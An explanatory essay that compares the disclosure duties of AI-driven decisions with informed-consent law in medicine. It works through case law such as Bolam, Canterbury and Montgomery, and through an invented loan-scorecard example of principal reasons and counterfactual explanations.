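# What explanation an AI owes the person affected by its decision

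## The decisions, the people affected and the kinds of explanation

Banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to predict how a patient will fare. An explanation here is information that helps the person affected understand how the decision was made. Lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists disagree about how much to tell that person and in what form. Their disagreement resembles a much older one in medicine about what doctors must tell patients before treating them.

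The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform the decision, such as a bank or a hospital.

The system's part in the decision varies: in lending, a score alone can decide the outcome, while in medicine a doctor usually stands between the software and the patient. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning…*, separates "decision-support" systems, which give doctors predictions or recommendations, from "treatment delivery" systems such as surgical robots. The vast majority of medical systems on the market are for decision support. A typical one estimates an intensive-care patient's chance of dying within 30 days. The patient then receives advice from a doctor, who may not mention that software helped shape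 it.

People can use an explanation differently depending on when they get it. A patient who hears about the risks before an operation can still decide whether to consent, while a loan applicant usually hears the reasons after the lender has refused. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds of information in the non-binding preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They propose that an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a better result next time.

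Doctors cannot tell patients everything, so medical law requires them to disclose only what is *material*, meaning sufficiently important to the patient's choice. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes this as a minimum standard of relevance to the patient's decision. Whether a risk is material depends on more than its size, so the judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) declined to reduce materiality to percentages. For example, a small risk of permanent hoarseness may matter little to most patients but a great deal to a singer.

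A *disclosure standard* is a rule that fixes which information a person must receive, and medical law and ethics offer three:

- Under the *professional-practice standard*, a doctor must disclose what competent practitioners customarily disclose.
- Under the *reasonable-person standard*, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant.
- Under the *particular-person standard*, a doctor must disclose what this individual would find significant, so far as the doctor knows or should know it.

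*Relevant Information and Informed Consent in Research* uses the name "subjective standard" for the particular-person rule. Mixed versions exist as well.

### Why researchers turned to informed consent

In informed consent, a doctor explains a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient then agrees or declines. Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024), a team that includes computer scientists, sociologists, engineers and physicians, treat the history of informed consent as a preview of the arguments to come over AI. The lessons in their position paper, *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, are based on history and discussion rather than an experiment.

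Doctors know far more than their patients, much as the builders of an AI system know more than its users, and a full technical account would be useless to most patients and users. Doctors also rely partly on intuition, and some of what they tell patients is a justification they put together afterwards. Explaining an opaque model after the fact involves the same difficulty.

Menon and colleagues conclude that an explanation can have value even when the person can do little with it, because giving one treats that person as capable of deliberating. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's principle of "explicability", which says that AI systems should be intelligible and that someone should be accountable for how they work. Giacobello links this principle to patient autonomy, which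 informed consent puts into practice.

Medical practice also supports leaving things out. The American Medical Association's ethics code tells physicians to judge how much a patient can absorb and disclose accordingly. Menon and colleagues propose the same for AI, with different explanations for different audiences and more detail where the risk is higher. They also acknowledge problems with medical consent. Everyone on their team had filled out a multi-page form at the dentist without reading it, and they say hospitals use such forms mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. A rule that demands explanations from AI could easily produce the same sort of paperwork.

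They call the comparison with medical consent "not a perfect match". Consent depends on a relationship between one doctor and one patient, so it suits explanations of individual decisions better than accounts of a whole system. Doctors are also bound by strong professional norms, and computer scientists have no equivalent. Lenders are even further from the medical case. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the applicant's interest.

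Some critics accept the medical model but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that consent has only required patients to understand a treatment's risks and benefits, not its mechanism, so demanding more of AI is a double standard. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, offers the reply that a patient who learns how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis keeps some dignity and is less likely to deny the diagnosis. The critics' argument seems stronger for treatments than for refusals. A patient can sensibly take a drug whose workings nobody understands, provided it works. An applicant whom a bank has turned down has no benefit to weigh, and whether consent is the right model for that situation is still disputed.

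### A refused loan

To compare the possible explanations, this section uses an invented lender that starts every applicant at 500 points. It adds 3 points for each £1,000 of income above £20,000 and 10 points for each year at the current address, up to five years. It subtracts 4 points for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio (yearly debt payments as a share of yearly income) above 30, and 25 points for each missed payment on the credit record. The lender approves applicants who score at least 460 points.

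Maya applies with the following figures.

| Factor | Maya's figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 500 |
| Income | £28,000 | +24 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | −60 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −50 |
| Years at address | 1 | +10 |
| **Total** | | **424** |

She is 36 points short, and the lender refuses her. If her debt-to-income ratio were 36%, the deduction for debt would shrink from 60 points to 24 and she would have exactly 460. Without the two missed payments she would have 474. With only one missed payment she would have 449, and the lender would still refuse her.

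Maya believes that both missed-payment records are errors. If she is right, the lender should have approved her under its own rules.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that explanations take time and effort, so society does not demand one for every decision. It tends to demand one when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was mistaken would be useful, and there is reason to suspect a mistake. Maya's case fits, but she can suspect the missed-payment records only if she knows that they exist and that the lender counted them, and she may need an explanation to find that out.

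### What the lender could tell her

The least the lender could give is *notice*, a statement that an AI system made or informed the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* explains that EU law treats notice separately from a right to an explanation. With notice alone, Maya would learn nothing about her credit record. Notice could matter more to a patient, who might otherwise assume that a recommendation was the doctor's unaided judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making and Informed Consent*, a narrative review, warns that "consent for medical AI" can conflate three issues: agreement to the treatment, whether the AI's role is material to that agreement, and the lawful handling of the patient's data.

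A *general account of the system* describes how it works for everyone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues liken it to explaining how to bake a cake without referring to a particular one, and they reserve the word "explanation" for the reasons behind a particular outcome. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the word for both. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes "process-based" explanations, about how an organisation governs its system, from "outcome-based" ones, about what happened in one case. For a scorecard as simple as Maya's, a complete general account would be hard to improve on, because she could calculate her score herself. But Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the model. Many models are also far too large for anyone to work through this way.

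*Principal reasons* are a short list of the factors that counted most against the person. US lenders have long had to give them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes the official commentary on the rule. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted.

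The commentary offers two ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as some invented averages for Maya's lender show.

| Factor | Maya's points | Average, all applicants | Maya's shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Maya's shortfall |
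|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +24 | +33 | 9 | +45 | 21 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −60 | −24 | 36 | −70 | none |
| Missed payments | −50 | −20 | 30 | −35 | 15 |
| Years at address | +10 | +20 | 10 | +20 | 10 |

Maya's main problems are her debt-to-income ratio and missed payments when she is compared with all applicants, but her income and missed payments when she is compared with those who just passed. Her debt-to-income ratio drops off the second list even though it lost her more points than anything else. The commentary permits both methods, and Barocas and colleagues could not establish whether lenders use either. Suppose Maya's lender compares her with all applicants and writes "debt-to-income ratio; missed payments".

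*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. The points in Maya's scorecard already do this: +24 for income, −60 for debt, −50 for missed payments and +10 for her address, measured from the starting score of 500. Her numbers are exact because the score is a plain sum. Menon and colleagues note that for complex, opaque models, we can only approximate which factors mattered most. An approximation can be wrong, so it matters whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the output.

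A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision, and ideally the smallest such change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find such a statement, they keep the model fixed and search for an altered applicant who gets the desired output while differing as little as possible from the real one:

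min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the desired output, which for Maya is 460. The squared term measures how far the altered applicant's output is from the target. The weight λ says how much that miss matters, and the search raises it in steps until the output is close enough. The last term, d, is the distance between the two applicants:

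d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. Dividing the change in each feature by that feature's MAD puts pounds, percentages and years on a common scale. This distance also tends to favour changing a few features over changing all of them slightly, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

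The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues built a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, and with race restricted to the dataset's two labels, the search produced absurd grade-point averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, it left earlier grades unchanged and gave usable statements, for instance that one student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34.9. For both black students in the group, the smallest change included being white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. The researchers warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race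 unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Maya's explanation could be sensitive in the same way. If the search leaves out her payment record and address and changes only debt and income, closing the gap takes either 9 percentage points off her debt ratio or £12,000 more income. If the MAD is 6 points for the ratio and £6,000 for income, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the lender tells her about her debts. Another lender with the same scorecard, but with applicants whose incomes have a MAD of £10,000, would get 1.2 for income and tell her about her income instead. Barocas and colleagues object that the scale comes from the lender's data and doesn't reflect the money, effort or time the applicant would need to make a change.

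They add that real actions rarely change one feature at a time. The £12,000 figure assumes that Maya's debt ratio stays at 45%, but a pay rise would lower it. If her debt payments stay at £12,600 a year, a salary of about £32,200 is enough. Telling her to earn £40,000 would be correct under the formula but would badly mislead her about the pay rise she needs.

Even a sound counterfactual is usually one of several. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts counterfactuals into five types under two broad forms, necessary reasons and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are concise, but a decision may not have any. Sufficient reasons always exist, though there can be many of them. In the everyday sense of those words, Maya has no necessary reason, because either reducing her debt or removing the missed payments would be enough to change the decision.

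Barocas and colleagues see different purposes behind the two styles. Principal reasons serve to justify the decision, because the applicant deserves to know what counted against her, while a counterfactual serves as advice. Advice tends to focus on whatever is easiest to change, so it can leave out a fixed characteristic that weighed heavily in the decision.

The counterfactual the lender chooses affects what Maya can do next. If it tells her that a ratio of 36% would have been enough, it offers her *recourse*, a way to get a better decision next time by changing her circumstances. If it tells her that she would have passed without the two missed payments, it gives her grounds for *contestation*, showing that the decision was wrong and should be reversed. Wachter and colleagues count checking the data for mistakes among the important uses of counterfactuals, but their distance formula can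 fail for missed payments. If more than half of the applicants have none, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The lender must then pick another scale or drop the factor from the search. If it drops the factor on the grounds that nobody can change the past, Maya will spend months paying down debt when she may already have qualified for the loan.

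## The professional-practice standard: what competent practitioners usually tell

Under the professional-practice standard, Maya's lender would owe her whatever competent lenders usually tell the people they refuse. Judges developed the rule for doctors, in cases where a patient agreed to a treatment and then suffered a harm nobody had mentioned.

### Natanson, Bolam and Sidaway

In 1955, Irma Natanson had a breast removed because of cancer, and her surgeon then sent her for cobalt radiation as a precaution. She lost skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest and sued the radiologist, John Kline. He testified that he had known he was "taking a chance". Natanson and her husband testified that he had not mentioned any danger. The jury found for Kline, but the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors that a doctor has a duty to warn.

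In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas held that a doctor need only make the disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances. Natanson, the patient, wanted a duty to disclose every hazard the doctor knows of. The court thought this too broad, partly because a full list could frighten patients away from treatments with very little risk. But Kline, her doctor, had said nothing about the dangers, and the court held that he owed her at least a reasonable disclosure. It ordered a new trial, where Natanson still had to prove her case and would lose if she had already understood the danger.

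English law already had a rule that protected doctors more. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had given him no relaxant drug and no warning, and their practice was to say very little unless patients asked. The expert witnesses disagreed about how much a doctor should tell such a patient. The judge told the jury, in what became known as the *Bolam* test, that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors do otherwise. The jury found for the hospital.

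In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors* (1985), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether the same test governed warnings about surgery. A neck operation to relieve persistent pain had left Mrs Sidaway partly paralysed. Her surgeon had probably told her that he might disturb a nerve root, but not that he might damage her spinal cord, a risk of less than 1%. He died before the trial, so nobody could ask him why. Mrs Sidaway lost because every expert witness, including her own, agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would have left out the same warning.

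Mrs Sidaway's defeat shows how much the burden of proof matters. Under the *Bolam* test, a patient must prove, with evidence from members of the profession, that no responsible body of practitioners would have kept quiet about the risk. Lord Scarman agreed that she had failed to prove her case but rejected applying the test to warnings. He wanted the court to decide whether a reasonable patient would care about the risk. A doctor who withheld an important risk for the patient's own good would then have to prove that this was a reasonable judgment.

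Lord Bridge took a position between Scarman's and a pure rule of custom. He thought medical evidence should primarily decide what a doctor must disclose, but he allowed a judge to overrule the profession when a warning was "so obviously necessary to an informed choice" that no prudent doctor would omit it. His example was an operation with a 10% risk of a stroke. He also thought a doctor must answer a patient's questions truthfully and as fully as the patient wants.

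Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, reports that US jurisdictions remain split "almost in half" between the professional-practice standard and a patient-centred one, with no clear trend either way. Hall is helping to draft the American Law Institute's restatement of malpractice law, a summary meant to guide judges. The draft sets out both rules without endorsing either.

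### Why leave it to practitioners?

Lord Diplock, the strongest defender of the *Bolam* test in the House of Lords, argued that deciding which risks to volunteer, and in what words, is as much a matter of professional judgment as the treatment itself. Lord Bridge added that a patient may give a remote risk too much weight simply because the doctor mentioned it. Diplock also suspected that judges, being highly educated and used to making decisions, would want all the information themselves and might wrongly assume that every patient does.

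Scarman accepted that only doctors can say how likely a risk is and how bad the injury would be. But he held that the patient has the right to decide whether to run that risk, and he found it strange that doctors should decide when she is entitled to hear about it. His objection seems right for a case like Mrs Sidaway's. Whether relief from pain is worth a small chance of paralysis depends on how she lives and how much pain she can bear, and a neurosurgeon has no special training in that. Diplock's argument works better for how to tell the patient, such as what to say first and how to put a small number into words.

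Custom also has the advantage of being predictable, at least for doctors, who can find out what their colleagues say. Bridge thought that a test based on "a reasonable person in the patient's position" was almost meaningless and would make the outcome of lawsuits unpredictable. Later events in the UK give this worry some support. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court replaced the *Bolam* test for warnings about risk with one centred on the patient. Devaney, Purshouse and colleagues reviewed the court decisions that followed in *The far-reaching implications of Montgomery for risk disclosure in practice* and found that judges had expanded the ruling in several ways. Patients gain less from the predictability of custom, because the *Bolam* test allows practices to differ, so two people with the same condition can lawfully be told quite different things.

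The third argument is that too much information does harm. The Kansas judges worried that fear could make a treatment more dangerous. Diplock claimed that mentioning a risk could only put the patient off a treatment she needed, if it had any effect at all. That is too strong because, as Bridge pointed out, a warning can also lead a patient to seek a second opinion. None of these judges cited measurements of how patients react. The argument is also much weaker in Maya's case. Her lender has already refused her, so an explanation has nothing to scare her away from, although a very long one could still make the part she needs hard to find.

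In *The Montgomery mistake*, Purshouse (2026) criticises the Montgomery decision, which he describes as the high point of a movement towards patient autonomy that until very recently looked set to continue. The legal scholar Kumaralingam Amirthalingam defends professional judgment over which treatments to mention, and holds that respecting autonomy "does not equate with freedom of choice for the patient" (quoted in Tan, 2024, *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*).

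Hall defends the professional standard on different grounds, suggesting that it may be converging with the patient-centred one. Medical schools and ethics codes now teach doctors to focus on what patients want to know, so a rule based on professional opinion should require nearly the same disclosures as a patient-centred rule. Early studies found few observable differences in how doctors talked to patients between states with different rules. Hall admits that the convergence is "somewhat speculative" and partly a hope. If he is right, the professional standard works well in medicine because doctors have changed what they regard as acceptable, and another occupation could not count on the same result.

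### Which alternatives count as reasonable

After *Montgomery*, professional opinion still determines some of what UK doctors tell patients. Doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend, but the judges in *Montgomery* did not specify who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *Back to the future*, Heywood and Miola (2025) call this an underdeveloped part of the law.

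The UK Supreme Court filled the gap in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital twice with chest pains, and doctors suspected pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital. At the trial, the family's expert said that cardiologists usually prescribe the drugs even without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. The health board's expert saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain.

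The judges unanimously found for the health board. They illustrated their rule with an imaginary patient who has ten possible treatments. If the doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would agree, she need not mention the other six. She must tell the patient about all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, even if she prefers one. Ruck Keene (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent*, notes that the English Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion that year, so the rule covers England as well as Scotland, where McCulloch's case began.

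The family's barrister, Robert Weir, argued that this "hollows out" the patient's right to choose, because a patient cannot choose a treatment he has never heard of. Stanley and Forsberg agree in *Disappointingly clinical*, where they call the decision inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warn that it could undo much of the progress made there. Tan finds the decision defensible but points out that Singapore's highest court had read the same passage of *Montgomery* the other way, to mean that the patient's point of view governs alternatives as well as risks.

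The judges rejected a compromise that would have required a doctor to mention a treatment she rejects but knows other responsible doctors would offer. Their main reasons were that it would put the doctor in conflict with her own judgment and make the law harder to apply. Stitt, in *Manufactured consent*, replies that mentioning a treatment is different from recommending it. Dr Labinjoh had discussed draining the fluid from around McCulloch's heart, though she did not recommend it. The judges also worried about bombarding patients with information, but mentioning one more option would hardly do that. Their concern about applying the law is more convincing, since courts would have to work out what each doctor knew, or should have known, about colleagues' opinions. Despite his criticisms, Stitt concludes that the court struck a reasonable balance.

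Lenders face a similar choice when they select a counterfactual. If the *McCulloch* rule applied, a lender that left past payments out of its search would only need to show that a responsible body of credit modellers does the same. It could then leave Maya's missed payments out of its explanation even if it knew that other modellers would include them.

### Whose custom would count for AI

In a medical case, a court can examine what doctors usually tell their patients. For an AI lending decision, it is less obvious whose practice to examine. The candidates include the developers who build the system, the lenders who use it and the auditors who check it. Developers know the most about the model but may never deal with an applicant. Auditors may know which explanations are accurate, but explaining refusals to the public is not their job. Lenders seem the closest match to doctors, because they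 make the decision and write the refusal letter.

But a lender's habits are poor evidence of what is good for applicants. Diplock trusted doctors to choose their words because they owed each patient a duty to try to heal her, and a lender owes an applicant no such duty. When most surgeons leave out a warning, they may have learned that it does more harm than good, but a number that most lenders leave out may simply be a trade secret.

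Lenders' custom is also hard to establish. US lenders give principal reasons because the law requires it, and Barocas and colleagues could not establish how lenders choose them. Mrs Sidaway could call as a witness a neurosurgeon who knew how other neurosurgeons spoke to patients. An applicant may struggle to find an expert who knows how rival lenders select their explanations, and because she bears the burden of proof, the lack of evidence counts against her. A new use of AI may have no established custom.

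If lenders customarily said nothing, a lender that said nothing would be safe on a strict reading of the *Bolam* test. Judges have found ways to avoid this result in medicine. The Kansas judges refused to accept complete silence, and Bridge kept the power to overrule a profession in obvious cases. The draft that Hall describes also sets a minimum, whatever other practitioners think. A doctor must normally explain the general nature and purpose of the treatment and answer relevant questions truthfully. The draft's standard is also what practitioners regard as acceptable rather than what they do, so a bad habit that the profession disapproves of is no defence. All of these limits would help an applicant, but they come from judges and drafters, and the custom of a silent industry would add nothing to the explanation.

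Supporters of the standard can reply that codes of conduct and standards bodies can create a custom, as has happened in medicine. *The last word on consent* (Foster, 2016) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, was telling them to take a patient-centred approach to consent by 1998, 17 years before *Montgomery*. Professional guidance is still developing. *Informed consent* (Upadhyay and Holme, 2026) discusses a consent toolkit that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, updated in 2025. A code could also work quickly, because a court that asks what practitioners regard as acceptable need not wait for everyone to comply.

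The medical precedent is less encouraging in other ways. Hall credits US courts, rather than the profession, with starting the revolution in how doctors regarded their patients. The General Medical Council can stop a doctor from practising, while Menon and colleagues found nothing like doctors' professional norms among computer scientists. If lenders wrote their own code, they would be judges in their own cause, which was Scarman's complaint about doctors. The UK's data protection regulator has already published guidance on explaining AI decisions, but if courts enforced it against lenders who had never accepted it, they would be applying a regulator's rule rather than a professional custom. Turning guidance into law can also change what it does. Arvind and McMahon, in *Responsiveness and the Role of Rights in Medical Law*, argue that the judges in *Montgomery* took their rule from General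 Medical Council guidance, but that the rule's effects differ significantly from the council's goals.

### What Maya would learn

Suppose competent lenders usually send refused applicants two short reasons. Maya's letter gives only "debt too high for income" and "missed payments". To show that her lender should have told her more, she would need an expert to testify that no responsible lender would send such a letter, but most lenders send letters like it.

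The letter is still useful to her because she learns from it that the lender counted missed payments. She believes she has never missed one, so she has a reason to check her credit record. She doesn't learn how many the lender counted, or which changes would have reversed the decision. If lenders had a duty to answer questions, like the one Bridge described for doctors, she could ask whether the missed payments changed the decision.

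She would first have to know about the errors on her record, and that depends on what lenders usually tell applicants, which she has no say in. If they usually gave only one reason, they would tell her about her debt, where she falls furthest short of the average applicant. She would then have no reason to look for the errors.

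## The reasonable-person standard: what an ordinary person would want to know

Under the reasonable-person standard, Maya's lender would owe her whatever information a sensible applicant in her position would consider important, regardless of how much other lenders tell the people they refuse. Judges in the United States, Canada and the UK adopted this rule for doctors in three cases where a surgeon or obstetrician had kept quiet about a serious risk.

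### Canterbury, Reibl and Montgomery

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had spinal surgery for severe back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when his case came to trial nine years later.

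Spence, the surgeon in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), testified that a warning might have scared patients away from surgery they needed. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, refused to accept that as a general excuse for not warning them. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably attach significance to the risk, alone or together with others, when deciding whether to have the treatment. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis met this test.

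The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar rule in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). Reibl had agreed to an operation meant only to lower his risk of a future stroke. During the surgery or immediately afterwards, he had a stroke that left him partly paralysed and unable to work. He was 18 months short of qualifying for his pension and never received it (McGivern and Ivolgina, 2013, *Legal Liability in Informed Consent Cases*). Chief Justice Laskin refused to let medical experts decide which risks are material, because that would "hand over to the medical profession the entire question" of what patients must hear. Laskin added that even a remote possibility is material if it could mean paralysis or death.

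Laskin then listed what a reasonable man in Reibl's position would have weighed, in a passage that Alexi, a legal research company, reproduces. Reibl had no neurological symptoms and there was no emergency. The operation carried a grave risk of an immediate stroke, while the danger of not operating lay at some unknown time in the future. With his pension so close, he had a good reason to wait. This non-medical reason made the timing matter far more to him than to a surgeon thinking only about strokes.

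Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies and face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and she believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders became stuck, his oxygen supply failed during the 12 minutes it took to free him, and he has cerebral palsy, which a caesarean would have prevented.

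The UK Supreme Court found for Montgomery in 2015. The first half of its test closely follows the American one: a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the same position as the patient. (The second half covers what the doctor knows about the individual patient.)

A doctor may still stay silent in an emergency, when the patient cannot consent and waiting would be dangerous. She may also hold back information that would seriously harm the patient, for instance by making him too distraught to decide rationally. The UK judges added that a patient can decline to hear about the risks. But neither court would let a doctor keep quiet just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor favours, which was essentially what Spence and McLellan had done. Canadian judges have kept the exception for harmful news very narrow. In *Informed Consent Ten Years Later*,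 Robertson (1991) analysed 117 Canadian cases from *Reibl* onwards and knew of only one reported case in which a patient's emotional state had justified a vaguer warning.

### Why the judges refused to set a percentage

Several percentages can describe the same danger. A rule such as "disclose every risk above 1%" would be much easier to follow, but it could have justified either warning Montgomery or not warning her. She had a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia. If it happened, the chance of an injury to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%. The Scottish courts that first heard her case focused on these smaller figures and saw no duty to warn her. The UK Supreme Court focused on the 9–10% risk, because shoulder dystocia is an emergency for the mother even when the baby survives unharmed. About 11%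 of the women affected bleed heavily after the birth, and 3.8% suffer the most severe kind of tear.

The importance of a risk also depends on what else the patient could do. The judges listed as relevant factors the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, the importance of the treatment's benefits, the alternatives, and the risks of those alternatives. In Montgomery's case, a caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. If the alternative had been just as dangerous, hearing about the 9–10% risk would have helped her much less.

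Earlier rulings show no consistent threshold either. The D.C. Circuit collected some American examples, and Robertson describes Canadian ones.

| Undisclosed risk | Chance | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Death, paralysis or other injury (US) | 3% | Disclosure required |
| Loss of an eye (US) | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing (US) | 1% | Disclosure required |
| Perforated oesophagus (US) | 0.2–0.4% | Doctor not liable |
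| Womb perforated by a contraceptive coil (Canada) | 0.1% | Disclosure required |
| Fatal reaction to an X-ray dye (Canada) | 0.001–0.0025% | Disclosure required |

The comparison is rough because the American courts did not all follow the same disclosure standard. Still, the size of the risks alone would not easily explain the list.

### Attaching significance and changing one's mind

A patient who sues over a missing warning has to prove that the doctor should have given it and that the failure to do so caused the injury. Judges decide whether there was a duty to warn by asking whether a reasonable person would attach significance to the risk, and they decide causation by asking whether the warning would have led to a different choice. These questions are different because people often care about information that does not change their minds. A patient in constant pain may worry a great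 deal about a 1% risk of paralysis and still choose the operation.

The D.C. Circuit rejected some writers' argument that doctors need only disclose a risk that would make the patient refuse treatment. The judges reasoned that two risks might together put a patient off when neither would alone. If doctors could leave out every risk that was tolerable by itself, the patient would never get to consider them together.

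Carole Arndt lost a lawsuit because of this distinction. She caught chickenpox while pregnant, and her doctor did not tell her about some of the risks to the fetus. Her daughter was born with disabilities. Arndt sued for the cost of raising her, saying she would have had an abortion if she had known. In *Arndt v. Smith* (1997), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada concluded that a reasonable woman in her position would have continued the pregnancy. Arndt wanted a child and distrusted mainstream medicine, the added risk was very small, and doctors would have advised against an abortion. Many pregnant women would want to hear about such a risk, but the majority did not believe that knowing about it would have changed Arndt's decision.

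In 45 of Robertson's 117 cases, the judge found that the defendant had negligently failed to disclose something material, but in 25 of those the patient still failed to prove causation. His count is old and covers only cases that judges decided, not settlements. Canterbury himself lost at his second trial. According to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses, the jury held it against him that he had agreed to another operation after the first had left him partly paralysed.

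A patient may also care about a risk that a reasonable person would ignore. Justice Cory, who wrote the main opinion in Arndt's case, imagined a patient who believes that a rash is a sign of evil spirits. A reasonable person would attach little significance to a small risk of a temporary rash, so the doctor need not mention it, even though the warning would have made this patient refuse the treatment. Whether he could prove causation depends on whose choice the judges consider. In Canada he would fail, because judges there ask what a reasonable person in his circumstances would have done. The UK judges considered what Montgomery herself would have done, relying heavily on McLellan's testimony that she would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean.

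### Why the choice should set the duty

The best argument for the standard builds on Lord Scarman's view that the patient has the right to decide which risks to run. The judges in *Montgomery* agreed, and they pointed out that doctors often differ over how much to tell patients because they differ in how much respect they think patients deserve, rather than because they disagree about the science. If that is right, a rule based on custom mostly protects doctors' attitudes. The D.C. Circuit also doubted that there was much of a custom to follow. Expert witnesses might be giving only their own opinions, and a court could mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of saying nothing.

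Under this standard, a patient also doesn't have to know what to ask. McLellan said she would have explained shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about specific risks, and the first judge held that general worries about the baby's size were not enough. Dorotheou (2015), in *Case Comment*, points to the Supreme Court's answer that such a rule denies patients information because of the ignorance they are trying to overcome. The American judges had made a similar point in 1972, adding that patients may be too frightened, overawed or ashamed to ask.

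The reasonable-person standard also benefits doctors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the ideal rule for patients would require doctors to disclose every risk the particular patient would find significant, but thought it unfair to make doctors guess each patient's private ideas. A doctor can work out beforehand how an ordinary patient would react, and judges are supposed to assess her on what she could foresee. She can therefore prepare much the same explanation for all patients in a similar position.

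A doctor cannot always predict whether a judge will find her explanation sufficient. The UK judges admitted that lawsuits would become less predictable than under the *Bolam* test, but accepted this in order to protect patients. That seems fair, given that lawsuits under *Bolam* were predictable largely because patients found them so hard to win.

The standard also changes what a patient has to prove. She still needs experts to establish how likely an injury was, but not to show that an ordinary person would care about it. This would help Maya a lot, because she could explain to the judge herself why the missing information matters, without finding an expert on other lenders' letters.

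### Who is the reasonable person?

Cory's opinion in Arndt's case gives a detailed answer to Lord Bridge's complaint that this test is almost meaningless. The reasonable person shares the patient's age, income and marital status, and the patient's reasonable beliefs, fears, desires and expectations. If a patient asks before nose surgery whether it could dull his sense of smell, the judge can assume that the reasonable person has the same worry. McGivern and Ivolgina describe a 2012 case in which an Ontario judge gave considerable weight to such personal factors, holding that a reasonable woman in the patient's position would have lived with pain and heavy bleeding to keep a slim chance of having a baby at 46.

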